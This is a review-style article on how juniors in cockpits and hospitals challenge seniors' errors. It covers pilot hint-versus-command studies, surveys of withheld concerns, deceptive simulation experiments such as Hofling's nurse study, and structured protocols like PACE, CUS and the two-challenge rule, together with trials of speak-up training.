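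In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) studied how pilots normally correct one another. They gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight written scenarios in which the other pilot was making a mistake. In one, the aircraft was heading towards a storm 25 miles away. First officers read about a captain's errors, and captains read about the same errors by a first officer. Each pilot wrote down exactly what he would say, and the researchers sorted the requests into six types, from most to least direct.

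| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Both faced identical mistakes, so the difference came from their positions. Accident records cannot separate the effect of a pilot's position from that of the situation.

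Captains and first officers both became more direct as the danger increased. Commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests. According to Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, the three most direct types together rose from 24 to 47 percent of first officers' requests, but hints were still the single type they used most. In dangerous situations, first officers also hinted more when the captain's mistake was embarrassing.

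A hint in this sense need not be timid. In a letter to the *Los Angeles Times* (1999), Fischer and Orasanu objected to a columnist who had treated hints as sugarcoating. They gave the example "You are 15 knots too slow", which states a problem precisely and leaves the captain to decide how to respond. Hints made up 38 percent of the American co-pilots' requests.

Among 376 pilots from three European countries, captains and first officers differed less in their wording than the American captains and first officers did. In attitude surveys, however, American cockpits had appeared less hierarchical than European ones. People's general opinions about hierarchy may therefore be a poor guide to what they say to a captain. Sex made little difference in a smaller comparison, where female captains gave commands and female first officers gave hints, as the men did.

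In another study, 63 pilots rated how well each kind of wording would work on them. Captains and first officers both rated crew obligation statements above commands, even in high-risk situations, and rated any request higher if it came with a reason. Captains also thought hints from a first officer were more effective than commands. That seems to conflict with Linde's finding, but the researchers had defined an effective remark as one that suits the problem and keeps the atmosphere in the crew positive. Captains were also unlikely to miss a hint in a questionnaire, because they weren't dealing with a snowstorm at the same time.

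The scenarios share that weakness, since pilots wrote their responses at leisure. The participants were also self-selected. In an earlier stage of the project, 161 of 1,000 mailed booklets came back. Pilots also wrote down only their first response. A first officer may well become blunter if a hint fails, and Fischer notes that the study cannot show what he would say next.

### Surveys of silence

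Surveys avoid the accident investigators' difficulty, because anyone who reports withholding a concern must have had one.

In *Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012), 1,751 airline crew members reported staying silent on half of the occasions when they could have spoken up. Pursers, who lead the cabin crew, and first officers were silent most often, followed by flight attendants and then captains. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressure.

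The order mostly follows rank, except for pursers, who outrank the flight attendants. One possible explanation is that pursers deal with the captain more often and so have more occasions when speaking up means contradicting him. If so, silence depends less on a person's own rank than on their distance from the person they would have to address.

William Martinez and colleagues tested that distance more directly in a survey of about 900 American interns and residents (doctors still in training). They asked how likely the doctors would be to speak up if a colleague broke sterile technique while inserting a central venous catheter. Murphy reports in *To err is human. To speak up?* that about nine in ten would say something to a nurse, an intern or another resident, but only about six in ten would to an attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. The breach was the same each time, so the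 gap of about thirty percentage points comes from who committed it.

The type of concern mattered even more than the colleague's rank. Only 9 percent of the doctors said they would speak up to an attending who was texting during a ward round. Martinez suggested that people see such behaviour as deliberate, so a comment on it sounds like a criticism of the person's character. The doctors were predicting their own behaviour, and they may speak up less often in practice.

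More recent surveys show much the same among trainees. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* (2024) reports a survey of healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Among the 771 with clinical experience, 88 percent had had a concern about patient safety in the previous month. Sixty-nine percent had stopped a colleague from making an error, yet more than a third had kept silent in a risky situation. Some must have done both, so it makes little sense to divide juniors into those who speak up and those who don't.

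A 2025 survey, *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, found that residents were more supportive of raising concerns than interns, who have less training, and more likely to believe that speaking up leads to change. The researchers attributed the difference to experience and responsibility, which is consistent with explanations based on either confidence or rank. Support also varied by hospital, so the workplace probably matters too.

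Silence toward seniors is common, and rank has a lot to do with it. But people who kept quiet about a worry seldom know what would have happened if they had spoken up. Some of those worries were mistaken, and some seniors would have carried on anyway.

### Edmondson's field studies

Edmondson's research bears more directly on results because she compared whole teams. Her 1999 paper, which introduced psychological safety, reports a study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing mistakes. Teams that did more of this also performed better. Confidence in the team's ability did not predict learning behaviour after she controlled for psychological safety.

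In 2003 Amy Edmondson published a study of 16 operating-room teams that were learning a new technique for cardiac surgery. The technique made surgeons depend more on information from the rest of the team than they did in conventional operations, so a nurse or technician who hesitated to speak could delay the whole team. Teams whose members found it easy to speak up adopted the technique more successfully. The most effective surgeons explained why the change was worth the trouble and played down differences in status.

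Both studies are correlational, and the influence could run in either direction. A team mastering a new operation has fewer failures to argue about, which makes it easier to speak. Edmondson also measured success across a whole project, and a team can learn faster because its nurses ask more questions, even if none of them ever has to stop a surgeon from making a serious mistake.

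## Simulated emergencies in which a senior is wrong

In a simulation, researchers can script the surgeon's behavior, which Edmondson could not do in her study of real surgeons. The surgeon can make the same mistake in front of every junior, while acting friendly in half the sessions and forbidding in the rest.

Researchers usually deceive the trainee, who thinks she has come for an exercise in teamwork. The patient is typically a mannequin with changing vital signs, and the senior doctor is an actor or a real doctor following a script. At some point the senior gives a harmful order or persists with a procedure that is plainly failing. In *Facing hierarchy*, for instance, obstetric residents in Ottawa noticed an abnormal fetal heart rate, and their supervisor then made a dangerous decision. Afterwards the researchers reveal the deception, and in many studies raters score how strongly the trainee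 objected.

For *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) told Canadian students that the research was about personality and learning. The analysis included 59 students, 40 training as respiratory therapists and 19 as paramedics. Each walked in on a doctor who was trying to put a breathing tube into a patient whose oxygen level was falling. The doctor was an authoritative-looking actor who kept trying whatever the student said. An instructor told him through an earpiece when to say that he was ultimately responsible for what happened.

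According to the researchers, every student realised that the patient was in danger. Accident investigators can rarely establish whether a silent co-pilot recognised the danger. Thirty-eight students (64 percent) challenged the doctor directly. The other 21 mostly asked questions and made suggestions until the scene ended.

### Scoring a challenge

Many of these studies use the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Score. "Advocacy" means stating a concern, and "inquiry" means asking for the senior's reasoning. The scale has six levels, outlined below with examples from Violato's students. The examples match the levels only approximately, because that study recorded only whether students made a direct challenge. "Bagging" means pumping oxygen into the patient by hand, which the doctor should have allowed.

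| Level | What the junior does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing about the problem | Stands back and waits for instructions |
| 2 | Hints | "I think that's a little low", about the oxygen level |
| 3 | States a concern or asks a question once | "Shouldn't the laryngoscope go down her throat?" |
| 4 | Keeps raising it and tries to start a discussion | Repeated requests such as "can we please bag?" |
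| 5 | States the concern and asks for the senior's reasoning | After noting two failed attempts: "what have you done differently the second or the third time?" |
| 6 | Takes over | "I'm going to start bagging ok", while moving past the doctor |

Violato and colleagues counted only the top two levels as direct challenges. Their definition also included plain statements that the doctor had to stop, which are at least as forceful as the example at level 5. Scores depend partly on using a particular form of words that researchers borrowed from training courses, so a trainee who has never attended such a course may score low for a clear objection.

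Even the simpler yes-or-no judgement takes some interpretation. Two observers watched the 59 videos separately, agreed on 51 and settled the other eight by discussion.

### Seniors who invite comments

The clearest evidence that a leader's words matter comes from Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*. They used a surgical simulator to teach 55 medical students a simple rule, to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. By random assignment, the surgeon either encouraged the student, with remarks such as "Your opinion is important", or discouraged questions, with remarks such as "Do what I say."

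Later the surgeon told the student to cut without burning. The researchers counted students as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students (82 percent) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) in the discouraged group. Allowing for the small sample, the true difference is probably at least 30 percentage points.

The researchers concluded that a discouraging environment makes trainees less likely to speak up. But they had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the surgeon who invited questions may have made students more likely to speak up, the discouraging surgeon may have made them less likely to, or both. The discouraging surgeon also told students to save their questions for next time, which is closer to forbidding them to speak than to being cold.

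Two experiments with anaesthesia trainees found much less. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, simulated a patient who was bleeding heavily and who, as a Jehovah's Witness, had refused blood transfusions. An actor playing a new staff anaesthetist ordered each of 49 residents from two Ontario universities to give the patient blood. Other actors played the surgeon and two nurses, and the whole team behaved either hierarchically or more equally.

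The median challenge score did not differ between the two groups, and most residents in both gave the blood. Seniority made more difference than the team's behaviour. Final-year residents challenged the order effectively, while second-year residents typically asked one question or stated one concern and did not press further.

In interviews after the session, one resident said she had deliberately phrased her objection as a question so that the anaesthetist would not feel challenged. In an unusually clear case of diffused responsibility, another had connected the bag of blood to the patient's drip but did not think he had given it, because somebody else had made the decision.

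Some residents may have complied for better reasons than deference. Dolenska (2013) objected in *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses* that under British law a refusal of life-saving treatment binds doctors only if it is written, signed and witnessed, and says that it applies even when life is at risk. Without such a document, the senior's order could have been lawful. In a letter printed alongside, Nethercott, who had seen a patient die after refusing blood, argued that the ethics were less clear than the researchers had assumed. *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room* (Wong, 2015) describes the refusal as an explicit written order, which answers part of Dolenska's objection. Even so, a resident who was reluctant to let a patient bleed to death may have complied out of conscience as well as deference.

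The other experiment avoids that problem because the senior's decisions were clearly wrong. Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015), in *Power and conflict*, put 34 trainees through an airway emergency with a consultant who was either strict and exclusive or open and inclusive. The consultant's decisions gave each trainee four chances to object. The median of the trainees' highest scores was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

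A 2019 review by Pattni and colleagues, reprinted in the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Hearing Commencing 16 September 2025* (2025), treats this as showing that the consultant's manner had no influence. The data don't support so firm a conclusion, because the difference was in the expected direction and, with about 17 trainees in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Even if an open manner doubled the share of trainees who challenged strongly, from 30 to 60 percent, an experiment of that size would miss the change more often than not.

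The experiment does show that openness was not enough. Even with the inclusive consultant, a typical trainee's best effort was somewhere between a single question and a repeated one while the patient was running out of oxygen.

Several differences could explain why the medical students responded so much more strongly. They had just learned a two-step rule, and the order broke it. They were also explicitly invited to give their opinion, and they had to decide whether to make the cut themselves. The anaesthesia trainees were in a confusing emergency and had spent years in operating theatres. Pattni and colleagues suggest that this experience of hierarchy outweighed one consultant's manner. If so, one friendly senior has little effect because the junior has already learned from others what usually happens to people who object.

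A senior's response to the first objection may matter more than the atmosphere beforehand. In a survey described in the same review, 175 American and 65 Japanese anaesthesia residents reported similar thresholds for challenging a senior. In both countries, the response to a first challenge affected residents' willingness to challenge again.

Researchers can't use most of these simulations to find out whether speaking up helps the patient, because the senior follows a script and carries on regardless. Kolbe and colleagues came closer in a 2012 study, summarised by Pattni and colleagues. They observed 31 anaesthesia residents and 31 nurses as they anaesthetised simulated patients, and found that teams in which people spoke up more also performed better technically. However, they did not assign anyone to speak up, and a nurse who knows the procedure well is likely to perform it better and to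 have more to say.

### Experience, onlookers and the senior's own claim to responsibility

Some groups of trainees do well. In *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, Beament and Mercer (2016) found that British anaesthetists in their first two years of training challenged a scripted error effectively. Those with one more year of experience did so faster and combined words with gestures. The researchers thought their trainees were more assertive than Canadian trainees in similar studies, and credited British training on speaking up. Only 13 trainees took part in the simulation, so the comparison between countries is very tentative.

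Experience affects both obstacles discussed earlier, because an extra year makes a trainee surer that the tube is in the wrong place and moves her closer in rank to the person holding it. Confidence alone may not be enough, since students in Violato's study who rated themselves more confident in airway management were, if anything, less likely to make a direct challenge.

Who the senior is matters too. In an experiment by Pattni and colleagues, 29 respiratory therapists faced either a male or a female anaesthetist, both following the same script, and challenged the woman more often and more forcefully. The researchers could not match the actors' height and build, so size may account for some of the difference. In another study in their review, 48 nurses found a computer-animated surgeon about as hard to challenge as a human one. The animated figure was still presented as a surgeon, so the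 result is better evidence about the role than about how people treat a machine's advice.

For half of the students, Violato and colleagues also had an actor play the patient's distraught sister, who cried, asked questions and talked to the patient. The researchers expected her to overload the students and make them more obedient. Instead, 17 of 20 respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor directly when she was there, compared with 6 of 20 when she was absent. Most of the paramedic students challenged him either way.

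The researchers noticed that her distress sometimes seemed to spur students on, perhaps because it made the danger harder to ignore. She also asked some of them directly whether they knew what to do, which obliged them to answer rather than stand by.

The effect of the doctor's claim of responsibility is harder to assess. All 21 students who never challenged him directly had heard the claim, and some backed away from the bed as soon as he made it. But 28 of the 38 who did challenge him had also heard it. The other ten spoke up so quickly that he had no time to make it or could not stop them with it. A few students used the claim to argue against him, including one who answered that "we're all responsible for the patient's condition." To measure the claim's effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group whose doctor never made it.

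### An overdose ordered by telephone

The best-known experiment on medical obedience took place on real wards in 1966. Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses and ask them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. The drug was fake and harmless. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it, and an observer stepped in before any patient received it.

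Hofling's team also asked other nurses what they would do if they received such a call. According to a teaching text from JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, these nurses did not expect to comply. Their predictions differed from what nurses did when they were actually called, so surveys in which doctors predict how they would react to a senior's mistake may also be unreliable.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the 21 had noticed the overdose and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The others had never noticed it. "Obedience" does not quite describe what all of them did, since the first group deferred to expertise and the second failed to check. Neither explanation requires fear of the caller, whom none of them had met, and both could apply to a dose recommended by a computer.

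Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, but they used Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues as they normally would. According to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of revision cards for psychology students, only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed. That is 11 percent, compared with 95 percent in the original experiment, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

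Knowing the usual dose of Valium could have helped nurses notice that the order was wrong and explain why to the doctor. A nurse who knew the drug could say, "That would sedate her too heavily," while one who had never heard of it could only point to the label. Simply Psychology suggests that nurses who could name the harm an overdose would cause found it easier to justify their defiance.

A nurse can easily test a doubt by asking a colleague. If the colleague agrees, the nurse becomes surer of herself and no longer has to object alone. If the colleague disagrees and is right, the nurse avoids an embarrassing call to the doctor. The colleague might also spot an overdose that the nurse has missed.

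The two studies cannot show how much each change contributed. Rank and Jacobson also had the caller use the name of a doctor the nurses knew, which one might expect to increase obedience, and nursing had changed in the decade between the studies. Separating the effect of knowledge from that of peer support would take four groups of nurses, one for each combination of a familiar or unfamiliar drug and the presence or absence of colleagues to ask. Still, no experiment on a leader's manner has produced a change this large, and Rank and Jacobson did not make the doctor any friendlier.

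### Hints in front of an awake patient

In most of these experiments, a hint counts as a failure or near-failure. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*. They ran 13 simulated obstetric emergencies at a Canadian hospital with 39 participants. In each one, an obstetrician had agreed to commit five lapses, such as responding late to a call for help or asking for a drug the patient should not have. The residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors on the team did not know the lapses were planned.

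They made very few direct challenges. Many said nothing about a lapse or raised it indirectly, and Taylor and colleagues sorted the indirect challenges into four kinds. Some people expressed their own uncertainty, for example by asking the obstetrician to demonstrate a step. Some presented an objection as a question "for my own learning". Others stated a fact without comment, such as how long the baby's heart rate had been low. Still others acted without speaking; a nurse might have the equipment for a caesarean ready when the obstetrician walked in.

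In interviews with 30 of the participants, the most prominent reason for this caution was that a woman in labour is awake and listening. Participants feared that open disagreement would frighten her and destroy her trust in the team. Obstetricians said they too preferred indirect challenges in front of patients. Pilots don't have this problem because passengers can't hear the cockpit, and patients in most earlier medical studies couldn't hear disagreements because they were under anaesthetic.

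Taylor and colleagues therefore argue that hospitals should stop putting the whole burden on juniors. They think training in direct challenges has had limited success and that staff already send plenty of subtle signals. Hospitals could teach senior doctors to listen for these signals and respond to each one.

Their own simulations provide some of the best evidence against relying on hints. The obstetricians knew they were making mistakes and expected to be challenged, but the lack of direct challenges surprised and unsettled them. They recognised many of the hints as challenges only in the discussion afterwards. An obstetrician who is tired, busy and believes she is right will probably miss more hints. One nurse described a real case in which she tried to signal her worries about an anxious patient's care and the team did not notice.

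In a notorious British case, Elaine Bromiley, a healthy young woman, died after two consultant anaesthetists and a surgeon repeatedly failed to get a breathing tube into her airway. Pattni and colleagues recount that nurses realised she needed a tracheostomy, an opening cut directly into the windpipe, and brought the equipment into the room, but the doctors did not use it. The nurses did almost exactly what one of Taylor's obstetricians described approvingly, though Bromiley was unconscious and could not have been frightened if they had spoken more plainly.

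Cases like hers make hints look less effective than they are, because no inquiry follows when a hint works. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether indirect challenges work as well as direct ones. In the NASA work on pilots' wording, however, captains acted less often on indirect suggestions from first officers, which suggests that hints do have a disadvantage.

Stating a precise fact, such as that the heart rate has been 60 for three minutes, leaves the doctor less to guess than asking "Do we have another option?" But reading out facts can also become a way to avoid challenging the doctor. Nearly all of Violato's students read out the falling oxygen level, and several did almost nothing else. Those who never challenged the doctor read it out five times on average, against three times for those who did, but their scenes also lasted longer, and the two groups read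 it out about equally often per minute. Only the students who challenged the doctor went on to say what should happen next.

The claim that participants were tactful because the patient was awake also deserves some scepticism. Taylor and colleagues were troubled that participants spoke of the patient mainly as an audience and rarely as someone they had to protect. Protecting her trust may be a considerate reason for tact, but it is also easier to admit to an interviewer than fear of the obstetrician. One resident said that if she called in a second senior doctor without an urgent need, the first would hate her for the rest of her training. The case of the distraught sister also showed that an onlooker does not always make people more guarded.

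### What a staged emergency can measure

Actors can play nearly the same senior for every participant, but they imitate doctors imperfectly. In some of Violato's first sessions, the actor handled the instruments so badly that students could see it, which gave them an extra reason to object. The seniors are also often strangers, so a resident who challenges one does not risk a relationship built over years. Sydor's team tried to restore some of that risk by telling residents that the new anaesthetist would soon be working with them. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack and colleagues, 2022) covers the same obstetric simulations from the leaders' side. The seniors in those simulations were real obstetricians, and the researchers told them to act as they might on a bad night but not to bully anyone.

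The scenes are also short, with Violato's lasting about a minute and a half on average. Students who challenged the doctor took an average of 77 seconds to do so, while one scene without a challenge ended after 73. A few of the students recorded as obedient may have just needed more time. A real emergency can give people longer to build up to an objection, although the delay may harm the patient.

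Participants also know that somebody is watching them, even when they do not know why, which could bias the results either way. A trainee may speak more boldly because no real patient or career is at stake, or she may go along with a strange order because she assumes the instructors planned it. Violato's team checked for suspicion by asking students whether they recognised the names of psychologists famous for research on obedience, and excluded one student who had guessed the study's purpose. But the students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier, which may have raised the rate of challenges.

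Hofling and colleagues avoided this problem because the nurses did not know they were in an experiment. This also meant the nurses could not consent, and some were very distressed when they learned the truth.

Differences between groups in the same simulation are more trustworthy than the overall rates, because every group faces the same artificial conditions. In Violato's study, 64 percent of students challenged the doctor, but the share who would do so on a ward may differ.

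The senior is wrong in all of these experiments, so a trainee who objected to every order would score very well. To find out whether an encouraging surgeon makes juniors better at catching errors, or only more willing to object, researchers would also need scenes in which the senior gives a correct order that looks odd.

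## Structured challenge protocols and trials of speak-up training

An order that looks odd may be a mistake, or the senior may have a good reason the junior does not know. Structured challenge protocols give the junior a way to raise her doubt before she knows which is true. They start mildly, with a question or an observation, and set out what to do next if the answer does not settle her doubt.

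One operation can illustrate the four best-known protocols. A surgeon is removing a gallbladder through small cuts, guided by a camera. To free it, she has to clip and cut the cystic duct, which joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. If she cuts the main duct by mistake, the patient may need major surgery to repair it. Her trainee, watching the same screen, thinks she is about to clip the main duct.

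### PACE

PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, devised it for co-pilots in the 1990s.

| Step | What the trainee does | What he might say |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks a question that could settle the doubt | "Can you show me where that duct joins the gallbladder?" |
| Alert | States what he sees and why it worries him | "It looks too wide for the cystic duct, and it seems to carry on up to the liver." |
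| Challenge | Says the plan is wrong and proposes another | "I think that's the main bile duct. Please don't clip it until we've X-rayed the ducts." |
| Emergency | Calls for a stop and for help | "Stop. Take the clip away. Could someone fetch Dr Khan from next door?" |

The trainee goes on to the next step only if his doubt remains. If the surgeon moves the gallbladder aside and shows him the join, he has learned some anatomy by asking one question. If she was about to make a mistake, the question lets her correct herself before anybody has said she was wrong. When the clip is already closing, he should skip to "Stop".

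MDDUS's *Risk* (2018), an article from a British organisation that defends doctors in legal disputes, recommends a similar ladder, worded by the team. It runs from "I can see a potential problem here" through "I'm worried" to telling the senior to stop. The article also describes a junior doctor whose senior wanted him to inject the cancer drug vincristine into a patient's spine, although it is safe only in a vein. He questioned the order repeatedly but never moved to a stronger step. He accepted the senior's reassurances and gave the injection, and the patient died.

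### The two-challenge rule

KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, traces the two-challenge rule to aviation and cites a US Army flying manual. Under the rule, a co-pilot who has challenged the captain twice and still thinks the aircraft is in danger may take over the controls. The rule also applies when the captain does not answer, perhaps because he is ill.

A trainee cannot take over an operation so easily, so the protocol from CRICO, which insures doctors at Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, ends differently. The trainee first raises the matter as something he would like to understand. If the reply does not address it, he raises it again, plainly, as a concern. If the second reply does not address it, he gets help from a third person, such as another surgeon or the nurse in charge.

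Because the rule sets a number of attempts, the person speaking up does not have to judge whether they have been insistent enough. But it also requires someone they can fetch, and there may be nobody available in the middle of the night.

### CUS

CUS is a set of three increasingly strong phrases: "I am concerned," "I am uncomfortable," and "this is a safety issue." The trainee might say, "I'm concerned that this is the main duct." If the surgeon carries on, the trainee says he is uncomfortable with clipping it before an X-ray, and then that this is a safety issue.

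The CUS phrases are easy to remember, but understanding them depends partly on training. A surgeon who has not taken the same course may think a trainee who says "uncomfortable" is talking about his feelings, and not recognise the word as the middle step of a formal challenge. CUS also doesn't include a step for saying what the surgeon should do instead. In DESC, a longer script that CRICO lists, the speaker describes the situation, expresses concern, suggests alternatives and states the consequences.

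### Advocacy with inquiry

The trainee says what he has observed and why it concerns him, then asks for the surgeon's view: "That duct looks wide to me, and I'm worried that it's the main bile duct. How do you see it?" In one of CRICO's examples, a nurse tells a surgeon that an instrument fell below waist level and may have contaminated him, then asks, "What do you think?"

A trainee who only asks a question leaves the surgeon to guess the reason for it, as with the anaesthesia resident who disguised her objection to a blood transfusion as a question. Stating the concern first solves this, but the question is still needed because the surgeon may know something the trainee doesn't, and a statement alone gives her no obvious opening to explain herself.

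Teams may respond less well to the same form when a senior person uses it. O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, describe a study by Dufresne of discussions held after simulated emergencies. Teams had lower psychological safety when the person leading the discussion balanced advocacy and inquiry in the first ten minutes. People can feel examined when the person in charge asks them to explain themselves, even if the wording is balanced.

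### What a protocol changes

People seldom talk like this at work unless somebody has taught them to. *Associations of form and function of speaking up in anaesthesia* reports on 53 teams observed while they put real patients to sleep at one Swiss centre. Of the instances of speaking up, 60 percent included an opinion and 37 percent an oblique hint. (One instance could count under several headings.)

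A protocol fixes the wording, so the trainee does not have to compose a tactful sentence when the surgeon is about to act. According to CRICO, clinicians on simulation courses have described not knowing what to say as one barrier to speaking up. Fixed wording also helps the surgeon recognise a challenge, which the obstetricians in Taylor's simulations often could not do.

The two-challenge rule also makes escalation normal, since a second attempt looks less like defiance when everybody on the team has agreed to raise an unresolved concern twice. It also obliges the senior to answer. If a surgeon says nothing or murmurs "it's fine", which could end the matter without a protocol, the trainee is expected to try again.

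In the model of the decision to speak, these changes lower the social penalty for a challenge and make it more likely to be heard. They do much less to make the junior confident that she is right, except where a question brings out new information. A rule for escalating a concern is of little use to someone who is giving it up, as the first officer of Air Florida 90 was when he began to doubt himself after repeating his objection once.

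CRICO considers a sequence of polite steps unsuitable when a trainee is about to cut a vital structure, and says a concern that is not urgent should wait if the surgeon is at a delicate point. Some units also use a code word in front of awake patients. When a team member asks for "clarification" or an "update", the staff move out of earshot to discuss the problem. That would address part of the worry about frightening a woman in labour, if there is time to leave the room.

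### Two Boston trials with different results

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anaesthesia residents the two-challenge rule and compared how they challenged colleagues in simulated operations before and after the teaching. According to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, the residents improved, but the researchers had expected much higher scores because they had told the residents they would have chances to practise speaking up. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the simulation when the residents already knew its purpose.

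*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) tested a 50-minute workshop on speaking up with fully trained anaesthetists from five Boston institutions, who were attending a compulsory course on managing crises. Thirty-five were randomly assigned to take the workshop before a simulated operation, and 36 to take it afterwards. The operation included three events that called for a challenge, one each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no significant difference to speaking up in any of the three events.

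With only 35 people in one group and 36 in the other, the trial could have missed a useful effect. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only a quarter of the participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist. If the workshop had raised a rate like that from 25 to 45 percent, a trial of this size would have missed the increase more than half the time. The result therefore rules out a very large improvement but not a modest one.

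The obstacles to speaking up that participants mentioned most included uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of other team members, familiarity with the person, respect for experience, and expected repercussions. The things they said helped included having a set form for speaking up, which the workshop supplied, and getting a second opinion, which it could not supply. They listed familiarity as both an obstacle and a help; knowing a colleague well can make a challenge easier to word but more awkward to make.

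Participants in both studies were also less likely to speak up to the circulating nurse, who fetches equipment and keeps records during an operation. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggest that the anaesthetists did not appreciate the nurse's role. Fear of a superior is unlikely to explain the result, because the nurse is not the anaesthetists' superior.

### What the comparison group learned

Later trials seem to contradict each other because their comparison groups did different things. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, compared anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor with residents who had received only general teamwork training. Those who had learned to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency. General advice to communicate well may therefore be a poor substitute for practice in contradicting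 someone.

*Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019) describes a week-long simulation course for 22 beginners, half of whom also had a lesson on speaking up. Scores for speaking up rose over the week in both groups, and the lesson had no detectable effect on them. The lesson may have helped assertive attitudes last. At follow-up, these attitudes had risen among trainees who had the lesson and had fallen back almost to the starting point among the rest. Because everyone took the simulations, the trial cannot separate the benefit of practice from the effect of growing more familiar with anaesthesia and the simulator over the week.

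*Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment* (Oner and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial with the most realistic test. It included 70 nurses from labour and postpartum wards. One group practised assertiveness, CUS and the two-challenge rule in simulations, while the other practised handing over patients. The researchers later staged an encounter on the ward about a patient with abnormal vital signs, and the nurses believed it was real. Raters who did not know which training each nurse had received scored her on a five-point scale, where 2 corresponds roughly to a hint.

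| Nurses | Speak-up training | Handover training |
|---|---|---|
| Labour ward | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Postpartum ward | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| All | 2.00 | 1.65 |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). The training helped postpartum nurses (p = 0.007) but not labour-ward nurses. Postpartum nurses in the handover group mostly said nothing, while those who were trained spoke up at close to the level that labour-ward nurses reached with or without training. Labour wards, with their frequent emergencies, may already teach nurses to speak up. Still, on a real ward, when nurses did not know they were being scored, even the trained ones typically got only about as far as a hint.

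### A trial with a follow-up after six months

Violato's group reused the scenario in which a doctor will not stop trying to insert a breathing tube, this time to test a training method. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed respiratory therapy students at two colleges in Alberta in 2022. All of them learned about CUS in class. Half also played a computer simulation that they could finish only by using CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a patient properly.

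About two weeks later, the students met the doctor with the breathing tube. To succeed, each student had to make three explicit challenges. Of those who had played the simulation, 18 of 23 (78 percent) succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 (70 percent) of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. Because most of the comparison group succeeded, a trial this small could reliably detect a benefit only if the simulation led nearly everyone to succeed. The trial did not test CUS itself, because both groups had learned it.

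Success rates differed much more between the two colleges than between the two groups. At one college, 19 of 20 students succeeded, and at the other, 18 of 30. The researchers learned that an instructor at the first college had championed challenging authority and practised it with students from the start of the programme. Nobody at the second college had that role. The researchers rightly call this observation anecdotal, because two colleges can differ in many ways. But it fits the nurses' results, and working for years among people who expect to be challenged may do more to encourage speaking up than an afternoon's course.

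Six months later, 34 of the students took part in another scene, in which a doctor inserted a tube into a patient's artery while the student checked a ventilator. The doctor wore unclean gloves, laid the tube on a pad that was not sterile, and finally threw it into a bin and took it out again to use. He politely dismissed the first two challenges and gave way at the third. The success rate was 56 percent both for students who had done the earlier computer simulation and for those who had not. Only three students used any of the CUS phrases.

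Many of the silent students had noticed nothing. Five of the 34 noticed the gloves, six the pad and 15 the bin. Videos showed students looking straight at the doctor as he broke the rules, but afterwards they could not remember him doing it. Nearly all of them could explain why it was wrong once somebody told them what he had done. They were concentrating on the ventilator and did not expect a doctor to reach into a bin. CUS gives people words for raising a concern, so it could not help students who had not noticed a problem.

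### Trials of 2025 and 2026

A good deal of recent work uses virtual reality, in which a nurse wearing a headset practises speaking up to simulated doctors. Hur, Choi and Jung (2025), in *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program*, compared 18 new nurses in South Korea who trained this way for 200 minutes with 18 who had 110 minutes of lectures and discussion. Both groups learned CUS and the two-challenge rule. Afterwards the headset group had better attitudes to working with doctors, and the improvement lasted six weeks. The groups did not differ in how clearly they rated their own communication, or in how many nursing errors and near misses they reported (p = 0.87).

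The data hardly support the researchers' conclusion that the programme enhanced assertive communication. The nurses rated themselves, nobody observed them challenging anyone, and one group had nearly twice as much training as the other. Assignment was also not random, because the first 18 volunteers went into one group and the next 18 into the other.

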